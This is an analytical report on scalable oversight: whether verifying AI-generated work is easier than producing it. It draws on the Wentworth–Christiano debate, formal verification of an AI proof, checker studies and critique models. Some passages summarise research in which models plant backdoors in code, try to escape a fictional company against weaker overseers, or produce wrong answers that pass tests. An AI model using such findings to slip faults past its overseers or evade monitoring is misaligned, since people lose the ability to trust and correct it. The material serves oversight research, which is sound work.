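The comparison is loose, because the classes describe how the work grows in the worst case across a family of questions, while the shop owner has one program. Some programs are easy to verify. One that ignores its settings needs only a single test, because it behaves the same under every combination. A short proof can also cover a billion cases. But most computer scientists believe that NP and co-NP differ, which would mean that some flawless programs have no short proof that they are flawless.

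### The case that checking is usually easier

Leike (2023) argued in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that, as a very general principle, evaluation is easier than generation. For example, spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can choose between smartphones they could never build. He acknowledged exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and wasn't sure that anyone has a good way to judge economic policy. But he thought the principle held for academic research, including AI alignment research.

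Leike expected ordinary RLHF to start failing once tasks became too hard for people to evaluate unaided. He gave the example of an AI system that writes a whole code base, where a person would miss many of the bugs. But if a second AI system names an input that causes a failure and the line responsible, the person can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it.

Paul Christiano made a similar case in reply to Wentworth. He thinks people's intuitions come from everyday experience, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Borderline cases are hard to judge, but a selector can refuse them. If Christiano asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile without measuring the first. Similarly, an owner who can't follow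 a program can ask for a clearer one.

Christiano agreed that confirming the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. His solution was to apply the principle that checking is easier than producing to the search itself. Finding a flaw may be hard, but confirming a correct claim about it is usually easy, so AI systems can search for flaws and people can check what they report. For example, an owner of the program that Kimi-K3 wrote for importing archives might never have suspected the file reader, but could have watched a harmful archive run a command on a test machine. This approach assumes that whoever finds a flaw can say where it is.

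### Wentworth's halting example

Wentworth accepts that a solution to an equation is easier to check than to find. But equations of this kind are in NP, which by definition contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the example shows that checking is easier than producing only for problems of that class.

His counterexample uses the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, but no method can correctly check, for every possible program, whether it halts.

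Several commenters objected that this compares writing one program of the writer's choice with checking any program at all. Programs that are trivial to write, such as those with no loops, are also trivial to check. A fairer comparison would require the generator to produce every program that halts, which is also impossible. The selector could also demand a proof along with the program and reject any proof that is too hard to follow.

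One commenter suggested a better example of something easier to produce than to check. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but checking that the result is a product of exactly two primes means factoring it, which is very slow if the number is long enough. Checking is harder here only because the generator knows the two factors and hasn't revealed them. A selector who is told that 8,633 is 89 × 97 can check this in a minute. Demanding a witness, such as these factors, solves this kind of problem, but it can't help when nobody has one, as when a programmer writes safe code out of habit and has no proof that it is safe.

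Wentworth answered these objections by saying that the checker has to cope with whatever proposals arrive, perhaps from an adversary. Sending back unclear proposals gives little protection against someone who searches for proposals that only look clear. Christiano replied that a third party could then point out the trick to him, and he would no longer find the program clear.

### Problems that people never notice

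Wentworth also doubts that everyday experience gives people a fair sample of problems. People outsource work that is easy to check, because they can specify and pay for it with confidence, so they see many problems where checking is easy and few where it is hard. He adds that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano replies that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if making a mistake meant a death sentence.

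Much of this disagreement is about how many flaws the checker has to catch. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and a reviewer has an independent 50% chance of noticing each. The reviewer finds at least one 99.9% of the time and all ten only 0.1% of the time. Christiano argued that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That is reasonable if finding one flaw leads the owner to reject the program or the developer to retrain the generator. It is not enough if the owner fixes the flaws the reviewer found and then runs the program when any remaining flaw could be disastrous. Another commenter asked how repeatedly finding and fixing problems could ever show that none were left. A search that finds nothing is good evidence of that only if the searcher usually finds flaws that exist.

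Christiano then asked for an example of a security flaw that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide bad behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

Wentworth replied that such counterexamples would mostly go unnoticed even if they were common, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. He pointed to the unreliability of juries as a sign that jurors can fail to recognise a real problem in one lawyer's case even when the other lawyer exposes it. A commenter noted that juries can also go wrong by misunderstanding the legal standard or choosing to ignore it.

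Christiano's best answer was that flaws vary in how hard they are to confirm. Researchers can look for flaws that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred. If they find plenty at one hour and almost none at ten, they have some reason to expect few that are nearly impossible to confirm. In software, someone who can't convince others of a flaw by argument can also demonstrate it by attacking the system. This answer is strong for programs but weaker for a plan whose effects take ten years to appear, because nobody can carry out the attack in advance.

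### Easy or merely easier

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces many of their disagreements to the assumption that checking is generally easy, which he guesses Christiano holds. Wentworth, by contrast, expects that if he researched a random object in his house, he would usually find a flaw he would gladly have paid to fix. He had earlier made the same argument about air conditioners.

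He gave examples of problems that he places outside NP:

- A buyer wants the best fridge for their own long-term values, but cannot write down a test for that.
- One of 100 workers makes a connector for a product that needs every part to work. The product fails, and the worker can't tell whether the connector was to blame.
- A contractor delivers a large piece of code. Stating formally what the code should do takes as much work as writing it, or more.

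The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that Wentworth was attacking the wrong claim. Shah and Christiano say that checking is *easier than producing*, not that it is easy. A fridge with hidden faults is evidence against their claim only if building a better fridge would be easier than noticing the faults. Another commenter denied that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, since Christiano considers it hard to judge whether somebody is good at their job.

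Even when a proposal is much easier to check than to produce, this helps only if the selector has the resources to check it. If a program takes 1,000 hours to write and 100 hours to check, the shop owner with one free afternoon still can't check it. Shah's claim could therefore be true while people go on buying bad fridges. In reply to a related objection, Wentworth said that he doesn't need most properties to be hard to check. If human survival depends on even one property of an AI system that people can't check, such as whether it is strategically deceiving them, then people can't safely leave alignment to AI.

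The fridge example has a separate weakness, which one commenter pointed out. NP classifies precisely defined questions, and "Which fridge is best for me?" isn't one. More computing power would not help, because nobody knows what to compute. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) separates tasks where missing information would settle the answer, such as a medical diagnosis that needs more tests, from tasks where correctness depends on subjective factors with no fixed value. Working out a fridge's running costs is closer to the first kind, and deciding how much a buyer should care about its colour is closer to the second.

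Whether checking is easier can also depend on how broad the question is. One commenter can approve a colleague's finished code much faster than they could write it. But they often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build without knowing the plan for the whole project, and would need to know still more to judge whether the company should be making that product.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

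In November 2026, mathematicians checked an AI-written argument far too long for anyone to read. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the points where a certain function equals zero lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Because the hypothesis is about every such point, finding one more exception would refute it, but no number of points on the line would prove it.

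Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Alpöge's Lean proof had 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code humans had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

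The proof acts as a witness for a claim about infinitely many cases, and checking it took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified four things:

1. The formal statement is a correct statement of the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid.

Computers did most of the work on the last three. Checking a longer proof this way takes a larger machine but not a cleverer reader. Readers must still trust the checking software, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that powerful AI models had helped people find a spate of bugs in Lean's core checker and in others that year. The communities therefore used several independent checkers. Two of them, including one that Breitner created, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false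 proof.

The first item still needs people. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, shows how a statement can go wrong with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

A Lean statement that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ looks right, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, though it would not accept a proof of it. A statement that is true but doesn't express the intended theorem is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

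This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of it more than a year earlier, and experts had vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Other statements are harder to judge. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of one important family of groups.

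A formal proof may also cover less than a reader assumes. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code did. In one case, the paper claimed to settle a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code was one of the paper's corollaries. Anyone who saw only that the code passed its checks could have wrongly concluded that the paper's main theorem had been verified.

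The shop owner would face the same problem with a program that came with a proof of its security. A computer could check a proof of any length, but somebody would first have to define "secure". If the definition left out commands hidden in data files, the proof could be valid and the shop could still have the hole.

Checking the proof's validity also did not reveal why the hypothesis is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge released no paper in ordinary language. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first gave the proof's length as over 250,000 pages, then said this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000.

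Explanation is progressing, but more slowly than checking did. Within five days, another group at Anthropic had used Claude to produce a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed both versions by computer and, with help from three AI systems, wrote a 265-page guide for human readers. The unfinished guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but fully proves none of them. Human experts had already worked through an earlier AI proof of a related result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, by October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

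De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the AI's work shouldn't be called a proof, because a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. This is a disagreement about what a proof is for. A cryptographer who only needs the hypothesis to be true can use the result today, while a number theorist who wants ideas for the next problem has to wait for an explanation.

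In Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the result to make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test". If he is right, AI should improve a program's speed faster than how well it will suit the shop over the next five years, because only speed gives training a clear target.

### Measurements in language models

In most measurements, language models check work better than they produce it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve difficult, open-ended mathematics problems and then judge the steps of their own solutions. Human annotators determined which steps were correct. Each model consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, although the reverse was true on a few problems.

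A model needs little skill at checking steps to score higher on it than on producing them, because approving every step would already make it agree with the annotators as often as its steps were correct. Suppose 70 of 100 steps are correct, and the checker catches 15 of the 30 bad ones but wrongly rejects 5 good ones. It scores 80% for checking, compared with 70% for producing, but misses half of the bad steps.

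Davidson and colleagues taught eight small open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. After each round of training, they tested whether a model could state the fact and whether it could judge a proposed answer, using a measure that gives no credit for approving everything. The models consistently learned to judge answers before they learned to state the facts. With more training, the gap usually closed as both abilities became reliable. Training on unrelated facts then reopened it, because the models' ability to state the original facts declined faster than their ability to judge answers.

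The gap reversed in one respect when the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version. The models became more reliable at producing the answer than at checking it. They stopped giving the old answer, but when asked, they still accepted both the old answer and the new one as correct.

| What the model has learned | Stating the fact | Judging a proposed answer | Which is easier |
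|---|---|---|---|
| Very little about it | Fails | Fails | Neither |
| Something about it | Often fails | Mostly works | Judging |
| Plenty about it | Works | Works | Little difference |
| An old version, then a new one | Gives the new answer | Accepts both answers | Stating |

Larger commercial models showed similar patterns with real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If Alice has the right score and Bob a wrong one, and the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of cases and only Bob's in 2.4%. Otherwise it accepts both or neither. For lottery numbers, which few people write about, the models never became reliable at both giving and checking them for any year. More reasoning did not close the gap between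 the two tasks.

Checking a proposal with a second company's model helps less than it might seem. On stock prices, models from OpenAI and Google were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as expected by chance. A person who treats their agreement as two independent checks will be overconfident, as investors may have been when two agencies gave a security the same rating.

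A checker's usefulness also depends on whose work it checks. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used one fixed checker, GPT-4o, with generators of different strengths. The checker helped weak to medium-strength generators most, and brought some of them close to stronger models. Strong generators make fewer mistakes, so a checker has fewer to catch. Their mistakes may also be harder to spot, and we can't separate these two explanations using the size of the gain alone.

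These studies tested AI checkers on questions with known answers, and a person may do worse. Wen and colleagues' raters had only a few minutes, and they misjudged nearly half of the programs from the approval-trained model. Checking a program may be easier than writing one for an expert with unlimited time, but that difference was little use to these raters.

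## How the unseen part grows as proposals become more complex

The programs that Wen and colleagues' raters misjudged so often each solved only a single puzzle. The owner of the online shop may soon want something much bigger, such as a payment system, without having any more time to inspect it. The fourth premise predicts that the owner will then see a smaller part of what matters. How fast that part shrinks depends on what makes the proposal complex, and "complex" can mean at least four things:

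- Number of parts: the payment system has a hundred functions instead of ten.
- Interactions between parts: discounts and refunds each work, but a customer who uses both gets back more than they paid.
- Length of the causal chain: the system pays for itself only if a faster checkout keeps more customers, and the extra sales persuade the bank to lower its fees.
- Distance from what the selector knows: the owner understands prices but not encryption.

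Length alone is a poor guide to how much a selector will miss, because a proposal's size, the interactions among its parts, its unfamiliarity to the owner and the reach of its effects can vary separately. A list of 10,000 prices has many parts but almost no interactions. An owner may understand none of the lines in a ten-line encryption routine. Advice to raise prices by 5% fits in one sentence, but following it could affect customers, competitors and suppliers for years.

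### Inspection on a fixed budget

Suppose the owner can afford 45 checks, and each check shows whether two parts of the system work together. A system with n parts has

n(n − 1)/2

pairs. Ten parts have 45 pairs, so the owner can check them all. A hundred parts have 4,950, and the same 45 checks cover 0.9% of them. Even ten times the budget would cover only 9.1%. Some faults also need three parts to coincide, and a hundred parts have 161,700 possible trios.

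If the owner checked individual parts instead, 45 checks would cover 45 of the hundred. As proposals grow, the share that a fixed number of checks can cover therefore falls much faster for interactions than for parts.

For some attributes, checking a sample is enough. An owner can roughly estimate what share of the functions are badly documented by checking 45 at random, and the estimate is about as good for a system of 10,000 functions as for one of 1,000. But if a single function leaks card numbers, a random sample of 45 will include it 45% of the time in a system of 100 functions and 0.45% of the time in a system of 10,000. The premise is therefore much stronger for attributes that depend on the worst part, as security often does, than for attributes that depend on the average.

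Missed flaws also accumulate. If each part has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the owner misses, and the parts are independent, the chance of at least one missed flaw is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 9.6% for 10 parts and 63% for 100.

The assumption that flaws are independent is doubtful when one generator writes every part, because the generator may repeat a mistake. Suppose the hundred parts come in ten groups of ten, and the parts in each group share copied code, so they are all flawed or all sound. The chance of missing at least one flaw drops back to 9.6%, but whenever that happens the owner gets at least ten flaws. If all hundred parts shared the code, the chance would be 1%, but the owner would get a hundred flaws at once. The average number of missed flaws is one in every case. Flaws could also be negatively correlated. If no two flaws ever occurred together, a hundred parts with a 1%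 chance each would always contain exactly one.

This calculation assumes that the share of parts with a missed flaw stays at 1% as proposals grow. If the owner's review time is fixed, that share grows too. Suppose 2% of parts have a flaw, and an owner who spends an hour on a flawed part finds the flaw half the time. With ten hours, the owner can spend an hour on each of ten parts, which keeps the expected share at 1%. If there are a hundred parts, the owner has only six minutes for each. If every minute is equally likely to reveal a flaw that is still there, the owner finds only 7% of the flaws, and the chance of missing at least one is 85%, up from 63% with an hour for each part.

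### Long chains and unfamiliar subjects

More time helps less with a long causal chain, because the evidence about its later steps doesn't exist yet. If the owner has a 95% chance of predicting each step correctly, independently of the others, the chance of getting every step right is 77% for five steps and 36% for twenty. These figures are too pessimistic for plans that the owner can revise. A shop that raises its prices and loses customers can lower them again, so the owner needs to foresee only what happens before the next chance to change course. Long chains matter most when the harm is irreversible or slow to appear.

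There is some evidence from AI checkers on whether selectors miss more as proposals move further from what they know, but it is mixed. *Variation in Verification* sorted problems by how many language models could solve them. On harder problems, checkers rejected more correct answers, but showed no consistent trend in how many wrong answers they caught. The checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, and on hard problems their own solution was often wrong. Such a mistake appeared in 39.1% of their rejections of correct answers on hard problems.

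A selector who behaved like that would turn down good proposals without accepting more bad ones. People can also accept bad proposals. Dong and colleagues' raters accepted a false explanation of meiosis because they didn't know enough biology to object.

### Mistakes by stronger generators

Stronger generators can write bigger proposals, and their mistakes are harder to find. *Variation in Verification* had 15 models check one another's answers. On mathematics problems, the checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so harder problems are unlikely to explain the drop. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, while strong ones would make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

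Automated tests show the same pattern. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) compared the original tests for a set of programming tasks with a more thorough version. Among wrong programs, 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and this share was 0.97 across 17 models, and 0.95 across ten models on a second set of tasks. Part of the rise may come from the tasks, since strong and weak models tend to fail on different ones.

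A generator whose mistakes are harder to catch can still be the better choice, because it makes fewer of them. The table combines Iyengar's two pass rates with invented accuracy figures, on the assumption that every correct program passes.

| Out of 1,000 programs | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | 900 |
| Wrong | 800 | 100 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
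| Wrong programs that pass | 12 | 31 |
| Wrong programs as a share of all that pass | 5.7% | 3.3% |

A program that passes is less likely to be bad if it comes from the strong generator, but a company that runs every program that passes ends up with more than twice as many undetected errors because it gets many more programs.

Some of this effect comes from using an old passing threshold with a new generator. Iyengar also looked at 19 reward models, which give a score instead of a pass or fail. At a fixed threshold, 16 of them let through more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the number fell to 9 of 19, which is what chance would produce. The larger model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong. A developer can correct for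 that by recalibrating the checker whenever the generator changes, but a fixed set of tests has no threshold to adjust.

Adding more checks helps less when the checkers tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, eight AI judges assessed 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a third of those answers were each accepted by at least six judges. A single judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, so if the judges had erred independently, six or more would have accepted the same wrong answer only about 15% of the time. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, but on a set of science questions it reduced acceptance by a quarter.

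Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, report a more hopeful result. They measured the probability a second model assigned to the first model's answer. On exam questions, this probability was lower for the wrong answer than for the right one in 73% of comparisons, while the first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer in 59%. How well the method worked was barely correlated with the gap in ability between the two models (0.11), so a checker with different training may be useful without being much stronger. But the second model was always larger than the first or about the same size, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. They didn't test a weak checker with a strong generator, which is the worrying case.

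### Overseers against stronger opponents

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did test weak overseers. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to get something past another, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

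A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time. A model's rating in a particular game can differ from its general rating, so the researchers measured how the two ratings are related. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system with a general rating 400 points higher.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success | Who gains more from greater ability |
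|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor code | Spot a deliberate fault in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargame | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% | Overseer |

The figure for debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge would score 50% by guessing. The estimates already assume that the overseer can use intermediate models, each supervising a slightly stronger one. The estimates fall further as the opponent gets stronger.

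These estimates also depend on extrapolating fitted lines. In the code games the models played, even the strongest opponents won only about half the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10% is a forecast for a larger gap between opponent and overseer. Stronger models did better in these games because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely than a weaker model's to fool the overseer.

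This seems to conflict with the evidence that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. One possible reason is that the backdoors were simple, while a real mistake can be as subtle as the reasoning that produced it. The backdoors had to fit in one program and pass automated tests, and Engels and colleagues say people would often find them obvious.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

An AI can also produce more proposals than people have time to inspect. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. An expert who needed one working week per manuscript would take about 14 years to read them all.

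OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on. A reader who checked only one of those two and trusted the construction could have found every other step sound.

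In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 more papers that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research at this level. Together with the withdrawals, these papers make up 2.4% of the manuscripts. The true share with errors is probably higher, since four days is very little time to read 722 papers. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so for most of the rest, readers could inspect the result but not the search that led to it.

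Volume is the easiest kind of complexity to handle because people can divide the work. With 722 experts, the reading would take a week. Dependencies are harder to divide. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so an expert who reads all 62 pages still has two more papers to check.

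About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and Xena notes that the three withdrawn ones did not. This is weak evidence that formal proofs prevent such errors, because one mistake caused all three withdrawals, and a single mistake would fall among the manuscripts without code about 55% of the time by chance.

### Large proposals that stay inspectable

Counting pairs assumes that any part can affect any other. The 722 manuscripts form 260,281 pairs, but nobody needs to examine them all, because the citations show which papers depend on which. Programmers can get a similar benefit by dividing a program into modules that communicate only through small, well-defined interfaces.

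If a hundred parts form ten modules of ten, each module has 45 internal pairs, and the modules form another 45 pairs with one another. That makes 495 pairs, instead of the 4,950 among a hundred parts without modules. Ten such collections, a thousand parts in all, can form a larger system, again connected only through interfaces.

| Parts | Pairs if anything can affect anything | Pairs with nested groups of ten | What 45 checks cover, without groups | What 45 checks cover, with groups |
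|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 495 | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 | 0.009% | 0.9% |

With nested groups, the number of pairs is 5(n − 1), so it grows about as fast as the program. A fixed budget still covers a shrinking share of the pairs, but a budget that grows with the program can keep that share steady.

This works only if the parts communicate solely through their interfaces. Two modules that look separate may write to the same customer database, so an error in one can corrupt data the other uses. An interface may also leave out the attribute that matters. For example, it may specify that a module returns the right list but not how quickly. Sometimes the owner can enforce the separation from outside. If the program that reads uploaded files has no access to the network or to other records, a security flaw in it can do much less damage,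 and a technician can check that restriction without reading the code.

Attached proofs can do even better, because the part a person must read may hardly grow at all. One of OpenAI's manuscripts takes 199 pages to prove a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Leech and colleagues, its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function concerned, so a person can read those lines and leave the rest to a computer. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one checker verifies Lean's whole shared library of mathematics in about 100 seconds. But the statement can grow too. Stating formally what the shop's payment system should do could take as much work as writing the system, which was Wentworth's worry about code from contractors.

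A large proposal can therefore still be inspectable, but keeping it so takes work that a generator may have no reason to do. The owner can provide a reason by refusing tangled programs, much as Christiano proposed to refuse unclear ones. This is practical for software, but a plan to enter a foreign market is harder to divide into modules, because what competitors and customers do can affect several parts of it at once.

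### Measuring the rate of growth

The studies of stronger generators varied who wrote the proposal and how hard the problem was, not how big the proposal was. They also mostly used AI checkers on questions with known answers. To find out how fast the unseen part grows, researchers could build pairs of programs with 10, 100 and 1,000 parts, plant known differences between the two versions, and have people choose between them in a fixed time. Suppose the share of important differences that people detect follows

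s(n) = c / nᵃ

where c is a constant and a is the rate to be measured. If a is zero, size makes no difference and the premise fails. People who can check only a fixed number of parts would produce a value of about 1, and people who have to check pairs without any helpful structure would produce about 2. If they detected 80% of the differences at 10 parts and 40% at 100, a would be about 0.3, and the formula would predict 20% at 1,000.

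The experiment would have to change one kind of complexity at a time, for example by adding parts while keeping the number of interactions per part the same. It would also need to weight each difference by the harm it could do. Otherwise, many trivial differences would make it look as if people were missing nearly everything. A second group, given inspection time in proportion to the program's size, would show whether extra time is enough to keep up with the added complexity.

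The other missing number is the share of serious harm that comes from interactions between sound parts rather than from one bad part. Records of real failures could supply it. A company can keep up by adding reviewers in proportion to its code if single parts cause nearly all the harm. But if interactions cause most of it and the code isn't modular, a system ten times as large could need about a hundred times as much checking.

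## Critique models that point out flaws to the selector

If a proposal is too big for its owner to search for flaws, another AI system, called a critique model, can search it and point out possible flaws. For example, it might quote the line of the shop's program that can run commands hidden in an uploaded file. The owner then has one claim to check, and a flaw is usually easy to confirm once it has been pointed out.

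If the critic misses a security hole, the owner is no better informed than before. If it reports a hole that doesn't exist, an owner who believes the report may reject the best program.

### Training a critic

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on human-written criticisms of short summaries. They then asked reviewers to find flaws in new summaries, with or without eight of the model's criticisms. People had deliberately hidden a flaw in some of the summaries. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it, so they still missed more than half. The share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed (73% without help, 71% with it), so reviewers weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested.

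A critique is also a proposal, and training a critic on people's approval can go wrong in the usual way. Somebody who rates a critique may not notice which bug it failed to mention, so training could reward a critic for sounding thorough. OpenAI's McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, dealt with this by planting bugs:

1. Contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a review.
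2. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. They rated several critiques of the altered code, including on whether each one mentioned the bug.
4. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train a critic, CriticGPT.

Because the raters knew about the bug, they could tell when a critique missed it. CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The code samples were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread over many lines, which may be harder to point to.

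### Flaws found and false alarms

A critic that makes more claims tends to catch more bugs, but it also makes more false claims. McAleese and colleagues made this trade adjustable. They generated 28 critiques of each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

where a higher λ favours longer critiques. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 1.4 and criticises five. With λ at 0.1 the first wins, by 2.2 to 1.9. With λ at 0.3 the second wins, by 2.9 to 2.6. The researchers could not say which setting would be best for training. A person can improve the trade, though. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments, and the results caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone with fewer invented ones.

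Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve current systems that review scientific papers. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a slightly misquoted number to a conclusion that contradicted the paper's own summary. The best system caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning.

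They also ran each system on the unaltered papers and had AI judges and automatic checks assess its complaints. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints were clearly false. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught the most errors, but 9 of its 69 complaints (13%) were false. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, caught slightly fewer errors, and 4% of its complaints were false. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so a reader who can't follow the mathematics would often be misled.

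The coding agent Claude Code caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61.0% when given detailed instructions. With the short request, it read the paper and replied without running any of its tools, but with the detailed instructions it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' numbers. An owner who just asks an AI system whether a program looks all right may get much less scrutiny than the system can provide.

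### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. Litvak ran the systems between March and June 2026, and the table shows six of the eleven in the results.

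| System | Planted errors caught | Comments on the ten papers | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The systems that caught more errors generally also made more comments. Litvak did not measure false positives, so we don't know how many of the other comments were wrong. Many could be right, since the original papers also had problems. Someone still has to read them all, and at five minutes per comment, GPT-5.5's 51 comments on an average paper would take more than four hours.

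An AI judge matched the comments to the planted errors, and Litvak only spot-checked the matches and the errors, so the exact scores are less reliable than the broad pattern. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements that the study was preregistered and that it reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without those statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

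### Why missing content is hard to criticise

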